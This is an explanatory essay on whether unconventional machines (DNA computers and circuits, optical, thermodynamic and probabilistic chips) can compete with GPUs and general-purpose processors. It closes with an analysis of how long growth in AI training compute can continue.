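Braich, Chelyapov and others in Adleman's group went much further in *Solution of a 20-Variable 3-SAT Problem on a DNA Computer* (2002). They looked for true-or-false values of 20 variables that would satisfy 24 constraints. They made a 300-letter strand for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, with 15 letters for the value of each variable. An electric field then pulled the strands through 24 gel-filled glass tubes, one per constraint. Short probes in each tube caught the strands that satisfied its constraint, while the others ran off. Warming the tube released the captured strands into the next one.

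Each tube took about four hours, so the filtering took four days. Extracting the surviving strands took another night, and the team then had to run a separate set of copying reactions to read each variable's value. They found the one correct answer. An ordinary laptop can test a million combinations against 24 constraints in well under a second.

The chemical process also lost correct strands. Braich and colleagues estimated that a correct strand had at least an 87% chance of surviving each tube, which leaves about 4% after 24 tubes. This loss was tolerable because they started with around 300 million copies of every combination. If a problem with 100 variables had 120 constraints, the same survival rate would leave one correct strand in 18 million, so the mixture would need at least that many copies of each candidate. Copying the survivors partway through would reduce the number needed,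 and the team thought this could extend the method well beyond the 30 or so variables that their starting quantity allowed. They still concluded that, without technical breakthroughs, optimism about competing with electronic computers "is not warranted".

### Why the DNA runs out

The number of laboratory steps in such experiments grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, but the amount of DNA grows exponentially, because the tube must contain at least one strand for every candidate answer. In 1995 Juris Hartmanis, a founder of the theory of computational complexity, calculated that Adleman's method would need DNA weighing more than the Earth for a map of 200 cities.

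The calculation is easy to repeat for yes-or-no variables. One letter of single-stranded DNA weighs about 5.5 × 10⁻²² grams, so a strand of 1,000 letters weighs 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ grams. Multiplying by 2ⁿ candidates gives:

| Variables (n) | Candidates | DNA needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.6 milligrams |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.65 kilograms |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 700,000 tonnes |
| 150 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | An eighth of the Earth's mass |

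Three more variables would require the rest of the planet's mass. Cutting the strands from 1,000 letters to 100 hardly helps, because it reduces the mass only tenfold, enough for about three more variables. Quantum search halves the exponent, whereas DNA computing leaves it unchanged and requires exponentially more mass instead of time.

The method looked most promising for codebreaking, where the number of candidates is fixed. In *Breaking DES using a molecular computer*, Boneh, Dunworth and Lipton (1995) estimated that DNA could find a key for DES, then a standard form of encryption, in about four months. They thought the method would work for keys of up to 64 bits, slightly longer than the 56-bit keys of DES. At 1,000 DNA letters per key, 2⁶⁴ strands weigh about 10 grams. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with an electronic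 machine that cost less than $250,000. The same DNA search for 128-bit keys, which are common today, would take about 190 trillion tonnes of DNA.

A better reply to Hartmanis is to use a method that doesn't try every candidate. In 1999 the computer scientist Uwe Schöning published one for 3-SAT that needs roughly (4/3)ⁿ random attempts for n variables, instead of 2ⁿ. With one strand per attempt, 100 variables would take about 3 × 10¹² strands, which weigh about two micrograms. But an electronic computer can use the same method, and 3 × 10¹² attempts are not many for a modern chip. The number of attempts also still grows exponentially, so 300 variables would take about 17 trillion tonnes of DNA.

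### DNA, bacteria and a chip on the same problem

In 2021 Lila Kari, Dan Nicolau and colleagues published a direct comparison in the *New Journal of Physics*. They chose the subset sum problem, which is also NP-complete: given a list of whole numbers, do any of them add up to a particular target? They compared three ways of checking every subset:

- **DNA.** Enzymes cut the sequence for one number out of half the molecules, then repeat this for the next number, until the tube contains every subset. The length of a molecule gives its total.
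- **Moving agents.** Bacteria or protein filaments travel through a maze of microscopic channels. At certain junctions each one turns to add a number or carries on to skip it, and the exit it reaches gives its total.
- **Electronics.** A program tries every subset. The team ran it for up to 50 numbers and extrapolated to a fast processor with 64 cores.

The calculations cover the volume, running time and energy of each method, but not the work of preparing the materials and reading the result. The chip was by far the smallest. For 30 numbers, the bacteria would take up about a millilitre. The DNA solution would fill 15 litres if every number was 1, and 74 million litres if the numbers were successive powers of two, because larger numbers need longer molecules. Part of the DNA volume is needed to make the answer readable. A gel shows a band only if it contains at least about a nanogram of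 DNA, so the solution must hold billions of copies of every subset.

DNA did best on running time, which grows by about 2.25 hours for each added number, while the other two methods slow down exponentially. The chip used about ten times as much energy as either of the other methods. No method was best on all three measures, and the researchers suggested combining them.

The result makes DNA look better than it is in several ways. At one instruction per step, the chip would need about a hundredth of a second for 30 numbers, while the DNA would need nearly three days. The two would take equally long, five days, at about 54 numbers, but by the study's own volume formula the DNA solution would then fill about 60 Olympic swimming pools, even with every number equal to 1. The chip also doesn't have to try every subset, because a method from 1974 splits the list into two halves and needs only about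 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. For 54 numbers that is 134 million steps, which would take a few seconds.

DNA computing loses its energy advantage once the energy needed to make the DNA is included. For 50 numbers, each molecule goes through about 50 joins on average during the calculation. Making the molecule takes more than 5,000 joins, one for each letter, each using a similar amount of energy. That is over a hundred times the energy counted in the study, which gave DNA only a tenfold advantage.

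### Circuits instead of searches

*Nano scale instance-based learning using non-specific hybridization of DNA sequences* (2023) recounts that the need for exponential amounts of DNA held back this line of research, and that researchers turned to other methods. The most important is strand displacement. A short strand is bound to a longer one, leaving a few of the longer strand's letters exposed. An incoming strand binds to the exposed letters, then pairs with the rest one by one until the short strand falls off. The released strand can trigger the next reaction, so researchers can chain these reactions into logic gates.

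Most DNA circuits do one fixed job. *DNA-based programmable gate arrays for general-purpose DNA computing* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an array of 24 gates that users can rewire into more than 100 billion circuits by adding different "instruction" strands. The researchers connected three arrays, with 30 working gates and about 500 kinds of strand, to solve quadratic equations. Signals fade in circuits with many successive steps, so the team used small folded DNA structures to store intermediate results and pass them from one array to the next.

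A single gate took up to 20 minutes, around a hundred trillion times longer than a gate in a modern chip. The huge number of molecules doesn't make up for this because all the copies of a strand in a gate circuit carry the same signal, unlike in Adleman's tube, where different strands represented different answers. A trillion copies therefore perform the same calculation a trillion times. *Chromatin‐associated condensates as an inspiration for the system architecture* (2025) acknowledges that a general-purpose DNA computer "remains to be achieved". In the pragmatic design it describes, an ordinary computer moves the liquids around.

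Researchers have also built neural networks from DNA. In 2018 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian at Caltech made one that recognised handwritten digits, but an electronic computer had to work out its weights first. Their 2025 version learns from examples. Caltech's *DNA-Based Neural Network Learns from Examples to Solve Problems* explains that the researchers represent each image, a 10-by-10 grid, with a mixture of 20 kinds of DNA strand. Training images switch on "molecular wires" that link a digit to its typical pixels, and the concentrations of these wires store what the network has learned. The network then shows its answer for a new image as a coloured glow.

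The network was right 53 to 81% of the time, depending on the digit, according to *A profile in courage*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay adds that the network works only once, because nobody can reset it, and that it cannot use backpropagation, the standard training method for electronic networks. It describes electronics as "vastly superior" for nearly every purpose. Cherry and Qian's achievement was to make learning happen in the chemistry at all, which took them seven years, including three on a first design that they abandoned.

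Qian's group has made progress on reusing DNA circuits. Earlier circuits consumed their fuel strands, as ECOticias' *They perform calculations using DNA that recharges with heat* explains. In October 2025 Qian and Tianqi Song published circuits that reset with a pulse of heat. Caltech's *Heat-Rechargeable Design Powers Nanoscale Molecular Machines* (2025) compares the strands to compressed springs. Heating and cooling return them to a folded state that stores energy, and an input strand releases that energy. Qian and Song showed that this works in both a logic circuit and a neural network.

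### What the circuits are for

The best reason to compute with DNA is to process molecular inputs directly. A chip would first need a sensor to turn a cell's chemistry into electrical signals. That chemistry often changes over minutes or hours, so a slow DNA circuit can be fast enough. Lv and colleagues used one of their arrays to classify microRNAs, short molecules whose levels change in some diseases. *DNA Sequential Logic Circuits for Reversible Counters and Dynamic Biomolecular Sensing* (2025) describes reusable circuits with a simple memory that recorded brief microRNA signals, detected toxins and tracked ATP, the cell's energy carrier, inside living cells.

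Huang and Noh (2025), in *DNA Circuits That Learn*, propose using Cherry and Qian's approach for medical tests that staff could retrain at the point of care. The LessWrong essay is more doubtful, because living cells mostly don't signal with short single strands of DNA. The ATP experiment suggests that researchers can overcome this problem for at least some molecules. *Erasable and Field Programmable DNA Circuits Based on Configurable Logic Blocks* (2024) also concedes that DNA circuits trail silicon in speed and scale, but argues that they are useful because they are small and compatible with the body.

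### Storing data is a different job

DNA storage archives data without computing on it. A machine writes the data into strands as a sequence of letters, and a sequencer reads it back later. DNA stores data very densely, at about one bit per cubic nanometre by Adleman's estimate, and needs little or no power to preserve it.

Microsoft nevertheless gave up on DNA storage. TechRadar's *We intend to launch our first end-to-end commercial DNA Data Storage solutions* (2026) quotes the company's Richard Black as saying the technology was "just not meeting the orders of magnitude gain" Microsoft had expected. In the same interview, Olivier Lauvray of the French startup Biomemory said his company would launch a commercial service before the end of 2026 and put machines in other companies' data centres around 2030. He acknowledged that DNA is unlikely to handle many separate reads and writes a second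 until it can also compute. DNA storage therefore does nothing about the memory wall, which concerns the time and energy needed to fetch numbers, not the space they occupy.

DNA storage and DNA computing could eventually be combined. *Emerging Approaches to DNA Data Storage* (2022) suggests that processing stored strands directly would avoid the slow conversion to digital form, which could help with searching a large archive.

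### Could DNA reduce AI's energy demand?

Park and Minev make the commercial case in *DNA computing could solve AI's single biggest systemic problem*. Hyunjun Park was then chief executive of CATALOG, an American company developing DNA storage and computing. They write that the computing power AI needs doubles every 100 days and will outgrow the energy supply. That rate would mean nearly 13-fold growth a year, compared with the fivefold growth Epoch AI measures for frontier training. As evidence for a biological solution, they write that the brain is 10,000 times more efficient than generative AI, and that the human body carries out about a thousand times more chemical reactions a second than a supercomputer performs operations.

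Neither comparison involves a DNA computer. The brain calculates with electrical and chemical signals between neurons. Most reactions in a cell keep it alive, and nobody can program them to multiply matrices. Park and Minev admit that the second comparison is "not computationally equivalent". They expect new technologies to complement chips in specialised areas at first.

Adleman's figure is a stronger argument, but it covers only the joining reaction, and the rest of the process uses much more energy. His 2 × 10¹⁹ joins per joule are about 14 million times the number of 16-bit operations that an H100 gets from a joule, so on joining alone DNA would be far ahead even if each operation took a thousand joins. But Qian and Song's circuits are reset with a heat pulse, and warming a single microlitre of water by 70 °C takes about 0.3 joules. An H100 could perform 4 × 10¹¹ operations with that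 energy. Comparing a 100-pixel image with two stored patterns takes about 400 operations, so the GPU could process a billion images for the energy of one reset. Waste heat might supply that energy, but someone would still have to mix a new set of strands for every image.

CATALOG's record gives the claim little support. insideHPC's *CATALOG Secures $35M in Series B Funding, DNA-Based Computation Expected Next Year* (2021) listed fraud detection and image processing among the first expected uses. Four years later, the company's chief technology officer presented its platform in Turek (2025), *DNA Computing With an Associative Memory*. The presentation was based on a paper whose title describes a demonstration of "writing and selection", meaning storing data and picking some of it out. Biomemory has since bought CATALOG's assets. When TechRadar asked about the pocket-sized DNA computer that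 CATALOG had promised by 2030, Lauvray said it was too early to discuss a date or size.

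## Can any new kind of machine replace the general-purpose computer?

DNA circuits, brain-like chips and quantum computers each suit a few tasks and do badly at most others. An ordinary processor is rarely the best machine for any one task, but it can run any program, and most competing machines have lost out to it because of that flexibility. The main exception is the AI accelerator, and several startups hope to repeat its success with chips that compute with light or random noise. The largest advantages claimed for these chips come from simulations of small tasks.

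### Tight limits and loose ones

In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, a 2014 review in Nature, the University of Michigan chip designer Igor Markov asked which limits constrain engineers in practice. He considered a limit tight if real machines come near it and loose if they don't. The limits that Lloyd and Bremermann derived from mass and energy are very loose. Such bounds would let Moore's law continue for another 150 to 600 years, while the industry's 2014 roadmap projected another 10 to 20.

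Engineers have also got round limits that looked firm. A lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than the light's wavelength, so the 193-nanometre lasers that chipmakers used should have been unable to print details finer than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used them for generations named 45 to 14 nanometres, partly by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. Other forecasts have been too optimistic. The industry expected processors to reach 10 billion cycles a second at the 45-nanometre generation, but they reached 3 to 4 billion. A 2004 roadmap forecast 50 physical qubits by 2012, about five years too early.

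Markov found only one reasonably tight limit that applies to computers in general. David Fisher derived it in 1988 from the speed of signals:

1. Suppose that processors cover a flat surface. After t steps, signals can have reached the processor that gives the answer only from processors within a distance proportional to t.
2. About t² processors lie within that distance. Each has performed at most t steps, so together they have contributed at most about t³.
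3. A calculation that takes T steps on one processor therefore takes at least about the cube root of T on any number of them. If the processors fill a three-dimensional block, the limit is the fourth root.

A calculation of 10²⁴ steps takes roughly 10⁸ steps when the processors are spread over a flat surface and 10⁶ when they fill a block. Stacking chips therefore helps, but getting the full gain requires taller stacks for larger problems. This scaling doesn't depend on what the processors are made of, so it applies to computers that use light or molecules as well as silicon.

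Markov expected new technologies to serve niches because they usually improve one component of a computer, while useful programs rely on all of them. Wires and the repeaters that boost their signals already used 30–60% of a chip's energy. Even if the remaining transistors used none, the chip's consumption would fall only 1.7- to 3.3-fold. Markov wrote that the most successful computers are "designed for the decathlon, rather than for sprint only". Ordinary chips also keep improving while a new technology matures, so it has to outperform later, better chips.

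Most of these judgements have held. Evidence for quantum speed-ups is much stronger than in 2014, but the best cases are still specialised ones such as simulating matter and breaking codes. Markov was wrong about which chips would justify the most advanced factories. He thought it likely that only CPUs, GPUs, memory and reprogrammable chips would, and that specialised circuits would use older processes, but Google, Amazon and Meta now have their own AI chips made on advanced processes.

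### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job has little effect once the rest takes most of the time. If a fraction x of the work runs s times faster, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − x) + x/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and a new machine can speed up 90 of them. A machine a thousand times faster cuts those 90 hours to about five minutes, but the other 10 hours remain, so the whole job runs 9.9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine would make the job only 10 times faster.

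| Share of work accelerated | Part runs 10 times faster | Part runs 1,000 times faster | Part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 91× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 500× | 1,000× |

The right-hand column matters most for exotic machines, which tend to offer enormous gains on one kind of step. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to chips that calculate using a physical process. Its example is the Kalman filter, a method for tracking something from noisy measurements, which requires inverting and multiplying matrices. If inversion takes three-quarters of the time, a chip that inverts matrices instantly makes the filter only four times faster. Energy savings are limited in the same way.

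Users can raise the ceiling by taking on larger jobs, in which the accelerated part often grows faster than the rest. If the 90 hours became 900 while the other 10 stayed the same, the greatest possible speed-up would rise from 10-fold to 91-fold. Designers can also raise it by changing the algorithm so that more of the work suits the new machine, as Aifer and colleagues recommend. Several of them work at Normal Computing, a startup that makes such chips, so they have an interest in this strategy's success, but AI researchers have already adapted their algorithms to the GPU in this way.

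### When specialised chips pay

Specialisation can bring large gains. Markov cites chips that simulated biological molecules 100 times faster than general-purpose hardware, and others that decoded video 500 times more efficiently. But specialised chips cost money to design, and a design may stop being useful when the algorithm it was built for is replaced.

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth analysed this trade-off in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). For decades, sales of general-purpose processors paid for better ones, which attracted more buyers. A company that designed a specialised chip had to recover its costs before ordinary processors caught up. In the early 2000s, processor performance per dollar rose 48% a year, enough to erase a hundredfold lead in 12 years. Between 2008 and 2013 it rose 8% a year, and at that rate the same lead would last 60 years.

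Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialised chips a company would have to make for the investment to pay off. When improvement in general-purpose chips slowed, the number fell from about 83,000 to 15,000 for a chip 100 times faster than a general-purpose one, and from about a million to 81,000 for a chip only twice as fast. The slowing of Moore's law therefore made specialisation attractive to many more users. They worried about the users left behind, because every large customer who switches leaves less money for improving general-purpose processors.

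Specialised chips also have a limit. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton used the data sheets of thousands of chips to separate the gains due to better transistors from those due to better design. The first chip for a task brings a big jump because its designers can remove everything the task doesn't need. Later generations have less to remove and depend increasingly on better transistors. Bitcoin-mining chips followed this pattern. On this account, specialisation is a one-off gain, and progress in specialised chips eventually slows along with progress in silicon. AI chips have not reached that limit, since better manufacturing still accounts for only about a third of their yearly gain in energy efficiency.

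### Why AI accelerators succeeded

According to Thompson and Spanuth, work suits specialised chips when it divides into many parallel parts, follows a regular pattern, needs few memory accesses per calculation and tolerates low precision. Neural networks largely meet all four, although they meet the memory condition least well.

Many other tasks fit the list without supporting a large industry. Neural networks differ because they can do many kinds of work using a narrow range of arithmetic. A network's weights determine what it does, so the same chip performing the same multiplications can translate a sentence, recognise a face or write a program. A chip that can do little except multiply matrices therefore has a huge market, and sales cover its design cost many times over.

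Specialized chips can be much faster than more general ones, but rivals can add similar circuits to general chips. In 2017 Google reported that its first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running trained neural networks, was 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of its generation. The same year, Nvidia began adding circuits for the matrix arithmetic used in neural networks to its GPUs, which could still run other programs.

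Accelerators have not made general-purpose processors unnecessary. A language model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations to produce one token, so using it to add two numbers is very inefficient when a CPU can do that in one instruction. AI agents write and run ordinary programs for such work, and AI servers contain CPUs that prepare data and coordinate the accelerators.

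The blog Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* treats the failure of the GPU's competitors as evidence against unconventional machines, since beating silicon would be worth a fortune and many people have tried. Supporters of these machines reply that GPUs won partly by luck, which researchers call the hardware lottery. Engineers designed GPUs for graphics, AI researchers then favoured algorithms that ran well on them, and other machines now have to run algorithms suited to GPUs. The reply is plausible, but it also means that a new chip needs its own algorithms, which must match the quality of today's models before any energy savings matter.

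### Computing with light

An optical computer can multiply by dimming a beam of light. If a beam's brightness represents 0.5 and it passes through a component that transmits 40% of the light, it comes out with a brightness that represents 0.2. A detector that catches several beams adds their brightnesses. A grid of these components and detectors can therefore multiply a list of numbers by a matrix as light passes through, much as memristor grids do with currents. Several colours of light can also share one path, each carrying its own signal.

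As with memristors, the grid needs converters at its edges. A 128 × 128 grid performs 16,384 multiplications for 128 numbers going in and 128 coming out, or 64 for each conversion. Larger grids do more multiplications per conversion, but small errors in brightness and temperature become harder to control. Beams of light also barely affect one another, so electronic circuits usually have to store the data and do the steps between multiplications, which limits the overall gain under Amdahl's law.

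The best photonic processor measured so far uses more energy per operation than a GPU. The American startup Lightmatter described it in Nature in 2025. It ran standard image and language networks at close to ordinary accuracy, performing 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power, or about 8.4 × 10¹¹ per joule. Nvidia's H100 GPU reaches 1.4 × 10¹² per joule at its peak. The gap may close, since Lightmatter's processor was an early product and the H100 a mature one, but the result shows that fast multiplication that uses almost no energy is not enough to make a computer efficient.

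Splitting Infinity calls light the most promising unconventional option but points out that optical components are 10 to 100 times larger than transistors, because they must be about as large as the wavelength they carry. It also notes that optical startups have switched from building computers to building optical links between ordinary chips. This goal is narrower but valuable, because moving data now uses far more energy than arithmetic does.

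### Computing with noise

Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips use randomness to compute, whereas ordinary chips spend energy to keep the random motion of atoms from flipping their bits. Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* describes a prototype from Normal Computing that inverts matrices. It works like a set of linked springs. The average squared movement of a single shaken spring is proportional to one divided by its stiffness. In a network of springs, the pattern of movement gives the inverse of the whole matrix of stiffnesses.

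The prototype had eight electronic circuits in place of springs. Natural noise was too weak to drive them, so the team added noise from a random-number generator, which itself used energy. Normal's next chip, CN101, does its processing digitally because that is easier to scale up. ARIA, the British government agency that funds part of the work, reports in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) that the chip passed its first test in August 2025. The thousandfold saving the company advertises is a target, and ARIA says it is unclear how far the approach can scale.

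Extropic, another American startup, makes the best-known claim. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, a paper by Extropic and an MIT physicist that a journal published in 2026, estimate that their design could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. Its basic component is the p-bit, a small circuit that switches at random between two values, with odds that a voltage controls. The design works as follows:

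1. A grid holds 4,900 p-bits. Some represent the pixels of an image, and the others help to capture its patterns.
2. Connections of adjustable strength link each p-bit to about 12 others nearby. The weighted sum of their values sets its odds. A sum of zero gives even odds, and a large positive sum makes the higher value almost certain.
3. Half the p-bits draw new values while the other half hold still, and then they swap. After a few hundred rounds, the grid shows the patterns that its connections make likely. Training adjusts the connections until those patterns resemble real images.
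4. A single grid trained on varied images tends to get stuck, because to move from one type of image to another it has to pass through very unlikely patterns. The design therefore uses a chain of up to eight grids. The first starts from pure noise, and each one removes some of it.

By the paper's estimate, one p-bit update takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. An image takes 9.8 million updates (8 grids × 4,900 p-bits × 250 rounds), or about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules.

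The team built and measured only the random-bit circuit. They simulated the rest on a GPU and used physical models to estimate the energy used by the connections and clock signals. The comparison favours the GPU by assuming that it always runs at the manufacturer's stated efficiency. Its weakness is the task, which was to produce tiny black-and-white pictures of clothing. When Jelinčič and colleagues moved to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they needed an ordinary neural network to translate the images into bits and back. That network was a tenth of the size of the one it replaced, so the total saving fell to about tenfold. The saving cannot rise much further until the network shrinks, however little energy the p-bits use.

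Extropic's plans for language models face the same limit. *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced Z1, a chip with 269,568 p-bits that should draw less than a watt. The company has finished the design and expects to offer early access in 2027. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimates how much energy several Z1 chips would use to run a small language model, with a conventional helper chip doing the steps that Z1 cannot. The layers that run on Z1 would use 468 times less energy than on an H100 at its theoretical peak. But the helper chip would account for 97% of the system's energy use, so the whole system would use only 14 times less energy than the H100 at its peak, or 139 times less than an H100 running at 10% of its peak.

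Those figures leave out the model's last step, which gives each possible next token a probability. On the helper chip, that step would take more than 450 times as much energy as everything else. If a GPU did it for both systems, and the step took as much energy as the GPU uses on the rest of the model, the 14-fold advantage would shrink to less than twofold. But Extropic assumes that the H100 uses 0.177 picojoules per operation, about a quarter of its actual figure for 16-bit arithmetic, so part of the comparison understates Z1's lead. The company expects a chip designed for language models to reach a thousandfold advantage by moving more of the work off the helper. That chip would also have to overcome a loss in quality, because Z1 links each p-bit to only 16 others, and Extropic's experiments suggest that sparsely connected networks learn less from each operation than ordinary ones.

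Other estimates are even larger but rest on simulations. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) calculates that a simulated machine for recognising handwritten digits would use less than a ten-millionth of the energy of digital arithmetic at one picojoule per multiplication and addition. A simulated design by Stephen Whitelam and Corneel Casert recognised 93% of handwritten digits, according to Berkeley's Molecular Foundry (2026), whereas ordinary networks exceed 99%. Whitelam told Quanta Magazine that present designs are only as capable as small neural networks of around 1990. Whitelam and Casert's work does remove one obstacle to wider use. According to Berkeley Lab, thermodynamic computers had been limited to linear algebra, but the simulations showed that they can also perform the nonlinear steps that neural networks need.

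Probabilistic hardware has made the most progress on optimisation problems. *PASS* (2024) describes a working chip, built on a 14-nanometre process, that used up to 23,000 times less energy than CPUs on some probabilistic problems. CPUs are a weak baseline, since ordinary accelerators can also be thousands of times more efficient than they are on suitable work. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a larger machine built at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The project's leader, Kerem Çamsarı, says the real question is whether such hardware can beat conventional machines on cost and speed "on the tasks it suits".

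In December 2026, researchers in Hong Kong and Zhejiang reported a chip that works on Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. According to GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026), the prototype handled 96 variables, which allow about 4 × 10²⁸ possible divisions. Its voltages settled into one division without trying them all, a process that can miss the best division. The team's fastest result, about a microsecond, came from simulating a larger circuit.

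### The room left in software

Programmers can also get more out of existing machines, as Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Science, 2020). They wrote a program to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer, then rewrote it step by step.

| Version of the program | Seconds | Speed-up over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | 1 |
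| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 47 |
| C, using all the cores | 69.8 | 366 |
| Also keeping data in nearby fast memory | 3.80 | 6,727 |
| Also letting the compiler process several numbers at once | 1.10 | 23,224 |
| Also using hand-chosen instructions for this | 0.41 | 62,806 |

Every version performed the same multiplications and additions, about 137 billion in all. The Python version wasted most of its time interpreting instructions, and even the C version left most of the processor idle or waiting for data. The speed-up of more than 60,000-fold needed no new hardware, and it far exceeds any measured speed-up of a new kind of machine over a GPU.

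The gain comes only once, and only where the code was slow to begin with. The final program already ran at about 40% of the computer's peak speed, so further tuning could make it at most 2.5 times faster. Leiserson and colleagues expected such improvements to be uneven and sporadic, since each program needs its own work. They also recommended better algorithms and simpler hardware. Most programs would gain less than the one in their example, because few spend nearly all their time on one regular calculation.

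AI developers have already captured most of this gain. Python programs for neural networks do their matrix arithmetic with code that specialists have tuned for each accelerator. According to Extropic, large models such as Llama 3 reach around 40% of peak speed, the same share as Leiserson's best program. Perfect tuning would therefore make their arithmetic at most 2.5 times faster, which equals about seven months of growth in frontier training compute.

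## Will growth in computing power for AI hit a wall or only slow down?

Tuned software, better accelerators and most of the proposed new machines would each provide gains equal to only months or a few years of growth at the present pace. How long that pace lasts depends mainly on money, electricity and factories. Growth is likely to slow around the end of this decade, because a few companies can't keep multiplying their spending and their share of the world's chips every year. A wall, where developers could get no more compute, is much less likely, because chips would keep improving and factories would keep making them even if spending stopped rising.

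### What the growth consists of

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year because runs use more chips, use faster chips and last longer. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 and faster chips for a factor of 1.36, so the number of chips in a run must have grown about 2.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4 / 1.36).

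| Source of growth | Growth a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 2.6× | 60% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| Faster chips | 1.36× | 19% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale. The figure for chips is what remains after the other two are counted, so it also includes gains from shorter number formats and any change in how fully the chips are used. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, ranks the three in the same order for the years since 2018.

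Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts training today is committed to today's methods and chips, while a rival who waits can use better ones. Suppose that progress multiplies the value of an hour's training by e^g each year, and that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of d years has to start d years before that date, so its useful compute is proportional to d × e^(−gd). This is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI puts progress at threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware, which gives

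g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so d = 1/1.40 years ≈ 8.6 months

The 90% interval for the best length of a training run is 6 to 14 months. On the present trend, frontier runs would reach the best length around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. After that, growth in computing power would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. Runs may already have stopped getting longer, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months.

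The supply of chips is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, which Epoch AI attributes to a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

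Individual sites are growing faster than total supply. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at xAI's Colossus in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. That is about 30% below what the trend would predict for that date, although companies may still announce larger sites.

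### Did scaling have only one or two years left?

The most prominent forecast of an early wall came from Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI. Dettmers became known for methods that store a neural network's weights in fewer bits, and explains in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that he left that field partly because its returns were diminishing. In December 2025 he had applied a similar diagnosis to GPUs as a whole, in an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can. His argument runs as follows:

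1. The memory wall gets worse as transistors shrink. Engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could keep it supplied.
2. GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as special matrix circuits, memory stacked beside the processor, and numbers of 16, then 8, then 4 bits.
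3. What remains is better arrangement of the chips in a rack or data centre, which will run out in 2026 or 2027.
4. Steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more compute. While GPUs improved exponentially, the cost of that compute rose only slowly. Now the cost has to grow exponentially too.

Dettmers concluded that scaling had one more year left, or perhaps two. As a doctoral student, he had similarly expected AI hardware to reach hard physical limits within a couple of years, and thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic. That earlier deadline has passed, and frontier training compute is still growing.

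Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads a low-level GPU software team at the cloud company Together AI, replied within a week in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's summary of the reply, *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and models answering users often use less than 10%. Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware. He said that developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, and that it was not yet clear what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips could do. In January 2026 Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the movement of data and Fu stressed unused chip performance.

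Recent prices don't fit the claim that GPUs stopped improving per dollar around 2018. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) compares the cost of complete training systems, including networks and buildings. A system of H100s cost about $45,000 for each 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a system of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, about $22,000. Performance per dollar therefore improved 1.4-fold a year over two years. Both figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, so none of the gain comes from using fewer bits per number.

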